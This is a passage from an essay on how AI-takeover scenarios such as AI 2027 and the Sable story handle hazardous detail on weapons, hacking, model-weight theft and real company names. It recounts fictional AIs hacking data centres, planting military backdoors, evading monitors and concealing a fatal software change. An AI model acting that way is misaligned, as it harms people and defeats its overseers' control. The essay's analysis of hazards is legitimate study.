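The technique also carries some risk, though probably a small one. Someone looking for a weapon could use a list of the properties that would make a disease unstoppable as a specification. But anyone who has lived through a pandemic already knows that silent spread makes a disease harder to control, and knowing which properties to aim for is very far from being able to produce them.

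Black-box descriptions closely resemble Bakerlee and Alexanian's description of an imaginary "SARS-CoV-X", which gives only its fatality rate and contagiousness. Veld's Agent-4 compares its candidates on the same two properties. The resemblance doesn't show that the scenario authors had read the biosecurity guidance and followed it.

People describe diseases without saying how they work even when no one has guided them to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists privately asked almost every leading figure in AI which risk worried them most. Nearly all named a killer pathogen "spreading too silently, widely and quickly to stop". This black-box description probably reflects how non-specialists think about disease. Novelists have used the technique for much longer. In *The Last Man* (1826), Mary Shelley wiped out nearly all of humanity with a plague whose cause she never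 properly explained.

The scenarios also depart from the guidance in places. Clymer speculates about the biology for several paragraphs, although Bakerlee and Alexanian rule this out. The AI Futures Project avoids such details in one ending of *AI 2027* but names a class of organism in the other. Neither seems to have adopted the guidance as a rule, since both scenarios follow it only in part.

### Drones, missiles and nuclear weapons

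The authors treat other weapons differently. The table shows how much they say about each type, with a specificity level for the weapon itself.

| | AI Futures Project | Clymer | Veld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Sizes, targets and purposes, with some operational detail in a footnote (3 to 4) | One sentence on their use against aircraft (2) | A dated attack on a data centre, with nothing about the drones (1) |
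| Missiles | New missiles that are harder to intercept, and new interceptors (2) | A two-week exchange, with the regions hit (1) | Cruise missiles that an AI helps to aim (1) |
| Nuclear weapons | Fear of a first strike (1) | A launch against Russian cities, in one sentence (1) | Threats only (1) |
| Chemical weapons | Two brief mentions, with no substance named (1) | A joking comparison (1) | None |

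*AI 2027* gives drones by far the most attention of any weapon. When the American and Chinese militaries start to rearm in 2028, a footnote gives "a more extensive (but still very incomplete) list of ideas", and two of the five are drones. The footnote describes what each kind would do and how it would reach its target, with a rough production figure for one and an approximate distance for the other. It is more specific than anything in *AI 2027* about the weapons that kill almost everyone two years later.

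There are reasonable grounds for the difference. Armies and journalists discuss drones openly, and a state that wanted thousands of underwater drones would have its own engineers. The potential harm is also smaller, since a drone can't copy itself and spread around the world. But the argument that any capable attacker already knows is weaker for small drones, which are cheap enough for groups without a navy to buy. The authors don't say whether they considered this.

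Nuclear weapons need hardly any explanation because readers already know what they do. An author can mention a launch and let readers imagine the rest. In Clymer's scenario, the AI U3 hopes that the war between the United States and China will turn nuclear, but it doesn't. When nuclear missiles are launched later in the story, Clymer describes them in one sentence.

Veld states in a footnote that neither hostile AI has managed to break into any country's nuclear command systems. This doesn't help an attacker, because it reports a failure without describing a method. It also explains why the AIs have to bargain. Authors could do the same for other weapons by stating which attacks the AI can't carry out.

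### The technology list on the book's website

In an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, list six of the technologies in the last chapter of the Sable story and tell curious readers where to find out more.

Most of the list is far beyond present engineering. It includes extracting hydrogen from stars for fuel, powering computers with the whole output of a star, and boiling the oceans to cool machinery. It also includes quantum computers, which exist in early forms, and artificial versions of the structures that make proteins in cells, which researchers are already trying to build. Many entries include a link or the title of a scientific paper.

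The remaining entry is a poison found in nature. Yudkowsky and Soares name it, describe it as among the deadliest biological substances known, and suggest delivering it with smaller versions of existing devices. A footnote cites an encyclopedia article and a technical paper. This entry is level 3, and it is the only item on the list that someone could obtain without a scientific revolution.

The authors call the chapter their best guess about what physics allows. They are fairly confident that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits, but much less confident about which technologies it would use. They also say that it doesn't matter how close it gets. The chapter is meant partly to give "a sense of scope".

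Naming the technology seems harmless for the star-sized projects. Nobody can act on the information, so publishing it early adds none of the risk in Bakerlee and Alexanian's worked example. The links are also useful because extracting fuel from a star sounds made up, and a reader can check that other people have studied the idea.

Technologies that are perhaps a decade away, such as the class of organism in Clymer's story and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, are harder to judge. Naming the organism could encourage somebody to work on it sooner, which would shorten the delay that makes it safe to name. Estimates of the delay are also uncertain. Clymer's plot depends on an AI compressing the decade into a few months, so an author who believes in rapid AI progress can't consistently rely on the technology being far off. But scientists publicised this danger so that others would avoid creating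 the organism, and a scenario that repeats the warning may help them. That is a reason to name the organism and explain why it is dangerous, but a much weaker reason to describe the laboratory.

Naming a present-day poison is the most sensitive case, although this poison is already famous. A potential attacker probably learns nothing new from the name alone. Naming it alongside a means of delivery goes further, because it gives the reader a combination. The suggested delivery partly relies on devices that only a superintelligence could make small enough, which keeps the practical risk low. But individuals can do more with existing science than many people assume. Brent and McKelvey give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

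The poison is also the least useful entry on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares want to show how far technology might go when a superintelligence pushes it to the limits of physics, and readers learn very little about those limits from a substance that bacteria already produce. They could delete the entry without weakening their argument and keep the links to papers about stars, which readers are more likely to need.

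## Describing hacking and the theft of AI models

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes the weapons that kill almost everyone in two sentences, but gives several paragraphs to the theft of the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, calls them an AI developer's "crown jewels". The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added.

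### The theft of Agent-2

In the main text, China's leaders order the theft, and an AI monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer. This is level 1 of the specificity scale. In an expandable box about the theft, the AI Futures Project names a commercial server, a type of weakness and the kind of insider help the thieves get. It also gives the number of machines, the amount of data taken from each, the transfer rates and the length of the operation. The box is therefore level 4, and these scenarios describe no other cyberattack in nearly as much detail.

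The box still doesn't explain how to recruit the insider or exploit the weakness, which are probably the hardest steps. Most of the figures are arithmetic about the size of a file and the capacity of a data centre's connections, rather than details of its security.

Some of the figures also make it believable that OpenBrain notices the theft but can't stop it in time, and they prepare the reader for what the company does next. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that OpenBrain shuts most of its external connections but has to keep fast links between the data centres that train its models. This defence makes sense only to a reader who knows that the file is large and takes time to move. The named weakness matters much less to the plot, because the rest of the story would be the same if the AI Futures Project had written only that the thieves got around the server's protections.

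In a separate supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) aims to explain and justify the scenario's assumptions about security, including those behind the theft. He draws on polls of security professionals, including one from November 2024 in which 21 of 27 people expected a state to steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. He invites readers to disagree with his estimates, but he doesn't discuss misuse or mention leaving anything out. The closest thing to a stated reason for the detail is in a footnote about the contract between OpenBrain and the Department of Defense. The authors admit there that they aren't at all confident about the type of contract but "chose something specific for the sake of concreteness". The same preference for concreteness could explain the detail in the box.

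Most of Dean's own numbers are harmless. He measures an AI's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, in hours of work for a top team of five people. He expects OpenBrain's best model to go from 10 minutes at the end of 2024 to 200,000 hours at the end of 2027. These figures are level 4, but they describe how good the AI is, not how to hack. One sentence about stealing research secrets is more practical because it gives two cheap methods and the price of one, though neither method would be new to a thief.

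The box has also changed since the scenario came out. A copy of *AI 2027* from July 2025 explains one step differently, gives slightly different figures and doesn't name the type of weakness. The current version seems to be a more specific rewrite. It may correct a mistake, since the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 to anyone who finds an error. Correcting errors improves a forecast, but each technical correction to an attack also makes the passage slightly more hazardous, because a plan that could not work isn't strictly an information hazard.

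### Cyberattacks elsewhere in the scenarios

The other attacks take up a few sentences at most.

| Scenario | Episode | What the reader learns | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent, the leading Chinese company | The attacks do little damage, because DeepCent has cut its outside connections | 1 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 offers to help the military | It could attack China without leaving a trace | 2 |
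| Clymer | U3 takes over its developer's data centres | The kind of program it uses and the components it replaces | 3 |
| Clymer | A copy of U3 reaches a foreign intelligence service | An informant inside the company receives it | 3 |
| Clymer | U3 sends a false order to an American warship | It breaks into a military channel and imitates a commander, with nothing about the break-in | 1 |
| Clymer | Satellites fail during the war | What the malicious software does to them | 2 |
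| Veld | China steals Agent-2 and later Agent-4 | The first theft is unsubtle and the second goes unnoticed | 2 |
| Veld | Agent-4 gets into military software | It leaves hidden ways back in | 2 to 3 |
| joec | The opening message | The AI already controls every device on the internet | 0 |

*AI 2027* gives less detail about attacks as the attackers get better. It describes human spies in a whole box, but Agent-5, which is far better at hacking than any human, only in a clause in the race ending. This fits the authors' comparison with chess. They can research what a spy agency might do but can only guess at the methods of a superintelligence. As a result, the most detailed attack in the scenario is also the one real people are most able to attempt.

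Clymer does the opposite. He knows more about programming than biology, yet his biological weapon reaches level 4 while his hacking never goes above level 3. The only substantial figure in the main hacking passage is an estimate of how long repairs would take, which is no use to an attacker. When U3 sabotages its developer's research, Clymer compares it to Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and gives no further detail. This is the kind of historical substitute the biosecurity guidance recommends. His complaint about how hard the story was to write comes after most of the hacking and just before the biology, so he may have found the hacking easier to write. If so, authors don't simply add the most detail where they know the most.

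The second theft in Veld's scenario uses "a similar approach to the theft of Agent-2", but he never describes that approach. Readers who know *AI 2027* can look it up in the box, so removing details from a sequel like this one achieves little while the original remains online.

In summarizing the Sable story, Kraus mentions only that Sable gains access to biology laboratories. That would be level 0 or 1, but a summary leaves out detail, and the book's account of the hacking could rate higher.

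### Reasons to be freer with hacking than with biology

The most obvious reason is that people can patch software. Describing a flaw does little harm once users have installed the fix, whereas nobody can update the human immune system. But the box in *AI 2027* names a type of weakness, which no single update can remove, and part of the theft depends on a person inside the company. Dean expects that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise OpenBrain's security from a level that stops criminal gangs to one that stops the most capable states. That is much faster than developing defences against every possible disease, but slow for a scenario where AI research speeds up a thousandfold within a year.

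Publication may also alert defenders. *AI 2027* reached politicians who would never read a technical report on computer security and told them that a rival state could steal the most valuable software in the world. That message needs only level 1. The engineers who might use the details already had better sources, such as the table of possible lines of attack that Nevo and colleagues included in their RAND report a year before *AI 2027* appeared. Dean's poll suggests that most specialists already expected such a theft.

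A third argument is that the thief in the story is a state, and states have their own experts. Lewis and colleagues made a similar argument about biology. The argument defends the box well, because the theft requires an informant, a hacking team and a data centre large enough to run the stolen model. However, Dean's own estimates weaken it. He judged that in December 2024 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably stop only individual professionals and small groups, with budgets of up to $10,000. The next category of attacker in RAND's scheme includes criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. So when the AI Futures Project published the box, people other than state spies might also have been able to steal a model.

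Computer security also has a tradition of openness, which biology largely lacks. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The two sides agree on a publication date and keep the details private until a fix is available. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a company can't ignore them. Publishing the details afterwards lets others check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

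The tradition supports the box less than it seems to. It allows people to describe a flaw after it has been fixed, but the box describes a theft that, by Dean's estimates, no leading company could yet reliably prevent. An author who found a specific flaw while researching a story could report it and publish the scene after the fix. With a general type of weakness, there is often no particular flaw to report and no date when describing it becomes safe.

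On the other hand, security researchers often discuss general weaknesses openly, including researchers who worry a great deal about AI. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how thieves might steal a model more easily, and two of its four authors work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks. The box is unremarkable by the standards of security research, and it probably gave a capable thief very little help. There is still less reason to publish it than to publish research, because researchers need technical details to design a defence and readers of a story usually don't.

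A less principled explanation may be that the four people who wrote the scenario's content wrote more about servers than about diseases because they knew more about servers. According to the *About Us* page, Dean specialises in forecasting AI chips and was finishing a master's degree with a focus on hardware. The page lists no biology background for any of the four. Clymer's story is a counterexample, but one author isn't enough to rule this explanation out.

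### The PHP emergency of October 2026

All these arguments depend on defenders having time to act, and AI may be reducing that time. A fix reveals something about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. This used to take a skilled person hours or days, but an AI model can do much of the work faster. That shortens the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks, which puts people who install updates slowly at greater risk.

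PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, shows how little time defenders can have to fix a flaw before attackers try to use it. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. The flaws let outsiders run their own code on a server without logging in. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the release. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that someone published a working attack online that week, and that security agencies told organisations to install the fixes or take their systems offline.

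Publicity did alert the defenders. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that within a day, Cisco, Red Hat and other large suppliers had advised their customers, and security companies were releasing tools to detect attacks. Installing the fix was harder than publishing it. InfoQ reports that people who run websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.

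The damage so far seems to have been smaller than many people feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported "mass activity" soon after the release, yet by 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. Both can be true if most of the activity was scans and failed attempts. Five days is a short time, though, and victims often discover a break-in much later.

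The episode shows that attackers can learn of a flaw before its fix is ready, which coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent. It doesn't prove that AI has made attackers faster, because people were exploiting flaws that had no official fix long before they had AI to help them.

Scenario authors can rely less than before on the argument that defenders will patch a weakness before anyone uses it. The AI Futures Project had already predicted the reason. In its chapter for February 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 can find and exploit weaknesses "faster than defenders can respond". An author who expects this soon can't also assume that patches will arrive in time. Dean is more optimistic about the longer term and tentatively expects defence to gain the advantage during 2028, but that doesn't help someone who publishes a scenario in 2026.

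The argument about states has also weakened. A criminal who reads about a type of weakness no longer needs to understand it fully, because an AI model may be able to look for real examples. Moonshot, OpenAI and other developers try to limit such help, but nobody can enforce safeguards on every copy of a downloadable model. A level 3 sentence about an unfixed weakness is therefore probably more hazardous now than in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. The change matters much less for level 1 and level 2 passages, such as the one about the United States' failed sabotage of DeepCent, because they contain no information about where an AI model should look.

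For an author who wants a real example, a recent flaw is a poor choice even if developers have already fixed it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further serious problem on 26 October that would not get an emergency fix. Arghire adds that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so attackers may be able to use the original flaws for years. An old attack that experts have studied thoroughly, such as Stuxnet, would make the scene just as believable with less risk.

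## Replacing real companies, officials and countries with invented ones

Many takeover scenarios place an invented AI developer and its models among real countries, agencies and suppliers. *AI 2027* invents the company whose model Chinese spies steal, but the servers holding the model are a real product. A thief would care about the servers, so inventing the company does little to prevent misuse.

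Each of these invented developers stands in for one or more real companies, and some of the names hide very little. OpenBrain, the leading American developer in *AI 2027*, combines the names of OpenAI and Google Brain, a former Google research group. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, sounds like a cross between DeepSeek and Tencent. Clymer calls his developer OpenEye, which is hard to tell from OpenAI when read aloud, and Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story has a company called MoogleBook.

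Other invented names don't allude to a particular company. Galvanic, which builds Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests electricity and perhaps Frankenstein. Veld keeps OpenBrain and DeepCent and adds two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.

The models also have invented names, since a name like GPT-7 would identify OpenBrain as OpenAI. OpenBrain builds Agent-0 to Agent-5, or the Safer series in the slowdown ending. NeuroMorph's models are Neuro-1 to Neuro-3, and Elaris has Elara-1 to Elara-3.

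### The reasons authors give

The AI Futures Project says it invented the company OpenBrain to "avoid singling out any one existing company". In a footnote, it gives the same reason for inventing DeepCent and adds that it considers DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others to have strong projects in China.

One reason to use invented names is fairness, which is separate from preventing misuse. A story that wrongly portrayed OpenAI as letting an AI kill everyone could damage the company even if it contained no dangerous information.

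Inventing a company also lets the authors avoid predicting which real one will lead. In April 2025 nobody knew which company would be ahead in 2027, and the plot doesn't depend on it. In the discussion of *Most Questionable Details in AI 2027*, one complaint is that the scenario never establishes why OpenBrain's dominance is inevitable, and a reader replies that the name is generic on purpose. If OpenBrain means whichever company is in front, the authors don't have to explain how it got there, only the size of its lead, which they put at three to nine months. Veld cut the lead to one month because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026.

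Using an invented company may also have suited Kokotajlo because he used to work at OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario. He could have criticised OpenAI by name, since he had refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. But readers might have mistaken a former employee's story about OpenAI for a leak, with no way to tell what he had seen from what he had made up. This motive is a guess, as the only stated reason is fairness.

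Veld doesn't explain the names of his two new companies, and Clymer doesn't appear to have given a reason for his. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain the name Galvanic either, but they explain the company's behaviour on the book's website. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* they write that if the developer took no precautions, readers might feel that the AI won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. So Galvanic uses other AIs to supervise Sable and sets traps to test it, which puts it towards the paranoid end of what Yudkowsky and Soares find realistic.

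*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* defends this portrayal of an invented company by arguing that real companies will probably blunder earlier, more often and in stupider ways than Galvanic. It adds that a story about a much more careful company would have been harder to write, because the AI would have had to be even smarter to get past the precautions.

Yudkowsky and Soares could not have adjusted a real company's level of care so freely. The portrayal would have looked like praise or an accusation, depending on how careful the company seemed, and reviewers would have argued about whether it was fair. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss real companies only in the non-fiction. In a note on the same website, for example, they cite a video in which the chief executive of xAI talks about deciding to take part in the AI race instead of watching it.

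### Where the invention stops

*AI 2027* and its 2026 variation draw the line between real and invented in almost the same place.

| | *AI 2027* | Veld |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Invented | Invented |
| AI models | Invented, with real ones for comparison | Invented |
| Political leaders and executives | Titles in the plot, some real names in footnotes | Titles |
| Agencies | Real, such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Council | Real, such as the Department of Energy |
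| Other organisations | Real, such as Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC and the New York Times | Real, such as GitHub and the New York Times |
| Countries | Real | Real |
| Sites | One real power plant in China, unnamed data centres in the United States | Unnamed data centres |

Similarly, OpenEye and U3 in Clymer's story are invented, but the war U3 starts is between the real United States and China.

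The countries would be hard to replace. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan because TSMC, which is based there, still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. An author could invent an island with a chip factory, but readers could no longer check the forecast against export rules, factory capacity or military deployments. An invented name would also do little to disguise China, since no other country could plausibly be America's main rival in AI, whereas several American companies could be OpenBrain.

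The AI Futures Project doesn't show the same concern for fairness to countries. China steals Agent-2, and its own AI is misaligned in both endings. In the slowdown ending, Chinese and American AIs secretly arrange a bloodless coup that removes the Communist Party from power. The American government doesn't behave well either. It chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose" and ends up in obvious control of a world government. But an American company eventually builds an AI that is on humanity's side, while no Chinese company does.

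Referring to politicians by title does little to hide who they are. Anyone who read *AI 2027* when it came out knew who was likely to be president and vice president in 2027. In the slowdown ending, "the Vice President" trails in the polls, recovers after the deal with China and easily wins the 2028 election. JD Vance, who held that office, read the scenario. Using titles does keep the text usable if someone else takes over the job, and it allows *AI 2027* to describe how a president might respond without claiming insight into one man's character.

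The names of real agencies go out of date, as politicians' names do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027, but the government renamed that body two months after the scenario came out. Veld uses the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The oddest real name to remain is that of the Tianwan nuclear power plant on China's coast. The AI Futures Project makes it the site of DeepCent's enormous data centre, which holds more than half of DeepCent's computing power by August 2027. In the same chapter, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, so the scenario names a real nuclear site that might become a target. It names no such site in America, where OpenBrain's campuses are merely "sprawled across the country".

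Naming the plant adds very little practical risk, because its location is public and only a state could carry out such an attack. Still, the name fails the deletion test for plot details, because the story only needs a site with a huge supply of electricity, and "a large nuclear power plant" would have done. The authors probably named it because, again, they prefer concrete details. A named plant has a known output, so readers can check whether the data centre could get enough power.

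### Recognising OpenBrain

AI 2027 contains many clues that OpenBrain is OpenAI. A chart of the computing power used to train successive models places OpenBrain's Agent-1 directly after OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenBrain has an office in San Francisco. It calls the document that sets out its models' goals and rules the Spec, and a footnote explains that this is OpenAI's term, while Anthropic calls its own version a constitution. To make its AI safe, OpenBrain follows a 2023 plan by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were then leading that work at OpenAI. AI 2027 also estimates how far DeepCent lags behind OpenBrain by comparing a DeepSeek model with one of OpenAI's.

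Some details of OpenBrain fit companies other than OpenAI. Anthropic is also based in San Francisco, and the authors' phrase for OpenBrain's AI workforce, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a footnote, the authors say that OpenBrain reflects their best guess about how hard a leading company would try to catch a scheming AI, and that a real one might try much more or much less. OpenBrain therefore sounds like a composite, but a reader who had to name one company would surely say OpenAI.

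In *AGI Probably Not 2027*, an essay from August 2025, the critic SE Gyges calls OpenBrain a "lightly fictionalized version of OpenAI" and argues that the story flatters it. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and needed investors to believe that its future models would be vastly more profitable than its current ones. *AI 2027* tells them roughly that. OpenBrain stays ahead of its competitors, the American ones are unnamed, and by October 2027 it is worth $8 trillion. In the slowdown ending, the government shuts down OpenBrain's main domestic rivals and sells it most of their computing power. Gyges argues that Kokotajlo kept OpenAI's picture of the future after leaving the company, but doesn't accuse him of promoting OpenAI on purpose.

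Defenders of the scenario replied online that its authors explicitly deny recommending what they describe, and that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. One added that the story would work just as well if OpenBrain were a different company. Another pointed out that most of the authors had never worked at a leading AI developer, and that Kokotajlo held similar views before he joined one. In the forum discussion of *AGI Probably Not 2027*, someone who appears to be Kokotajlo wrote that he disagreed with most of the critique but was too ill to answer it that week.

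Gyges was not persuaded, arguing that Kokotajlo had disagreed with OpenAI about at least one serious thing when he left over safety, but could still share most of its assumptions. Gyges also rejected the idea that any company would fit the story. He thought Google, for instance, would be more likely to use a greatly improved model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public, so a story about Google would have gone differently.

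Gyges is right about the resemblance and makes a good point about Google. A supposedly generic company still has a particular business model, and OpenBrain's looks like OpenAI's. The claim that the portrait is favourable is much weaker. OpenBrain keeps its best models secret and gets round a promise to share them with British safety testers by defining "deployment" narrowly. Its chief executive "feigns neutrality" while arguing for a plan that keeps a suspect AI running. In July 2027, 60% of the public disapproves of the company. In the race ending, its AI kills almost everybody.

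The replies about the authors' motives do little to settle whether *AI 2027* helps OpenAI, because authors can mean to warn people about a company and still make it seem unbeatable. The answer depends on what investors and officials concluded from the scenario, and neither side offered much evidence of that.

### Allegations against nobody in particular

Even if most readers recognise OpenAI, the invented name leaves open which of OpenBrain's actions are meant as predictions about OpenAI. AI 2027 describes a company that Chinese spies have infiltrated for years and that sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. If the scenario used the real name, each of these would be a prediction about identifiable managers, and OpenAI could reasonably demand the evidence. AI 2027 instead claims only that a leading AI company might behave this way.

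The difference is clearest in Veld's scenario. A hospital network asks Neuro-2 to update the software that controls its medication dispensers. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the program faster, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the model knew about the danger and didn't tell the engineers. If Veld had written this about Claude or Gemini, people could have shared the paragraph as news.

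NeuroMorph is also harder to identify. It excels at coding, which might suggest Anthropic, but so might Elaris Labs's reputation for reliability and its greater concern about being able to follow its models' reasoning. Veld's invented names therefore disguise real companies better than OpenBrain does, although he needed to make his companies more distinct from one another than the AI Futures Project did.

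None of these authors gives defamation as a reason for inventing names, and an invented name isn't a complete defence against it. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court upheld damages against a novelist who had based a character on a real therapist. She had changed his name and appearance, but people who had attended his nude group therapy sessions recognised him. A company suing over *AI 2027* would have a harder time, because it would need to show that readers took the story for a statement of fact, and few people would read a chapter dated two years ahead that way.

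The invented names do the least to hide real people in the slowdown ending, when the heads of several AI companies join the committee that controls OpenBrain. "A few of these people are fantasizing about taking over the world," the AI Futures Project writes, and adds that people have discussed the possibility behind closed doors for at least a decade. The footnote names real people, quoting an email made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. In it, Ilya Sutskever told both men that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on AI, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The email also mentions Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship.

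The email is real, and it expresses a worry about dictatorship rather than a plan for one. But the footnote places four real people next to the most serious accusation against the fictional executives. An author who invents a company to be fair could check for this problem by reading the footnotes as a hostile journalist would. Moving the email to a separate essay on concentration of power would have kept the evidence without implicating those four people.

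Stand-ins also make the AI Futures Project's concrete predictions harder to check. In the scenario, OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue and six gigawatts of electricity in 2026. If one real company has the highest revenue and another has the best model, a critic and a supporter could each pick the company that suits their case. The AI Futures Project could have avoided this by stating in advance which company would count as OpenBrain, such as the one with the most computing power.

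### Scenarios that name real companies

Kokotajlo hasn't always used invented names. His 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", names OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind. But in it these companies mostly build larger models, which they were already doing, and the scenario ends before any AI seizes power. His switch to invented names by 2025 fits the idea that authors use them once the story requires a company to do something terrible.

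L Rudolf L's "A History of the Future, 2025–2040", which came out in the same month as Clymer's story, also follows AI companies under their real names. It deals mainly with how AI changes the economy, politics and everyday life. Real names are useful there, as Gyges's remark about Google helps explain, because the author can draw on what readers already know about each company's products and habits instead of building up several invented firms from nothing. But such a text ages quickly, because a merger or a change of chief executive can make it outdated within months.

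Naming real companies in a scenario may also affect their share prices. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a scenario written as a memo from 2028. It describes an economic disaster rather than an AI takeover. The AI systems do what their owners want, but office workers lose their jobs and stop spending. Citrini called the memo a scenario, not a prediction. It named publicly traded companies, including DoorDash and Mastercard, and described how AI would eat into their businesses. Financial journalists linked the memo to a fall in the shares of several such companies when markets next opened. Other news was also worrying investors, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the memo.

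If the journalists were right, an openly hypothetical text can cost real companies money within a day. Even if no one believes the whole story, traders may sell because they expect others to. The harm can also occur when the scenario is false, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, and a check for such hazards would miss it.

A takeover scenario gives investors less to act on, because selling a company's shares would not protect them from a takeover. They are more likely to react to the early chapters, which describe lost contracts, stolen models and fatal accidents. Stand-ins are most useful for these events, and Veld's dispensing software is a good example. Naming a supplier such as Nvidia, which only sells a large number of chips in *AI 2027*, carries much less risk.

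## Review by advisers and the rules of forums

Before releasing a scenario, an author can ask outside experts to check the draft for dangerous content, a form of prepublication review. Most of these scenarios had outside readers of some kind. But a reader can thoroughly check whether a forecast is plausible without ever considering whether a paragraph could help someone build a weapon.

### Who read the scenarios

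*AI 2027* has the fullest record of review. The AI Futures Project writes on its *About Us* page that hundreds of people reviewed the text, and it names about 80 of them. They include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. The scenario's introduction gives a lower figure of more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts. The authors don't explain the difference.

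Everything the AI Futures Project writes about these readers concerns accuracy, ideas or style. It describes its goal as predictive accuracy and credits the company FutureSearch with independent forecasts of timelines and revenue. It doesn't mention asking anyone to look for dangerous content, and it credits nobody as an adviser on biosecurity or computer security. A reviewer who noticed an alarming sentence might have pointed it out anyway. The finished text doesn't show whether a specialist checked the weapon passages in both endings, because one could have read them and found them harmless.

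Before publication, the AI Futures Project also invited anyone interested in reviewing the scenario to get in touch. An open invitation helps accuracy because it attracts reviewers the authors wouldn't have thought to ask. But it is a poor way to check for hazards, because everyone who reads the unchecked draft sees any dangerous detail in it. An author who wants both kinds of review would do better to have one or two specialists check the draft for hazards before circulating it widely.

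The tabletop exercises tested other parts of the story. In each one, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, and the scenario starts in April 2027, after China has stolen the leading company's model. Starting there is a good way to explore what governments and companies might do next, but it gives players no reason to examine how China carried out the theft, the most detailed attack in *AI 2027*.

Review continued after publication. The AI Futures Project pays people who find errors, and offers at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It lists Clymer's story as one of three existing works that would meet this standard, although that story contains the most detailed weapon passage of any of these scenarios. The summary of the programme includes a quality requirement but doesn't mention safety. Nobody seems to offer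 a reward for privately reporting a dangerous sentence, though adding one would cost little.

The other authors give shorter credits. Veld thanks one person for helping to conceive his scenario, seven for "feedback and discussion" and another for writing tips. He doesn't credit any of them with looking for hazards, though a specialist would have found little to object to in a story that never names a virus. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired him, but this doesn't show whether a biologist read the laboratory passage. He worried that experts would see through his inventions, so he may not have had one to consult while he was writing.

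*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had readers before publication, since Soares mentions the reception of early drafts in his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He doesn't explain there what those readers were looking for. The book's online supplement includes the list of technologies with a named poison. In the supplement's credits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors work, thanks its communications team for assembling the material and its governance researchers for help with a draft treaty.

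Two related projects documented their process more carefully, and they too were mainly interested in accuracy and clarity. The YouTube channel AI in Context retold the Sable story in a video and published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It made most of the changes to simplify the plot or to bring Sable closer to current AI systems. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, convened an independent group of experts, whom it describes as specialists in advanced AI, to give structured feedback on its own AI scenarios.

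None of these credits records a search for dangerous content, but someone may still have searched. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the AI Futures Project has named at most about 40% of its reviewers. A biosecurity specialist might not want to appear in the credits of a story about human extinction, and an author who thanked one for help with a particular chapter would show readers where to look for dangerous detail. People reviewed most of these works for accuracy, or at least read them, but there is no record of whether anyone checked them for hazards.

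### The bird flu papers

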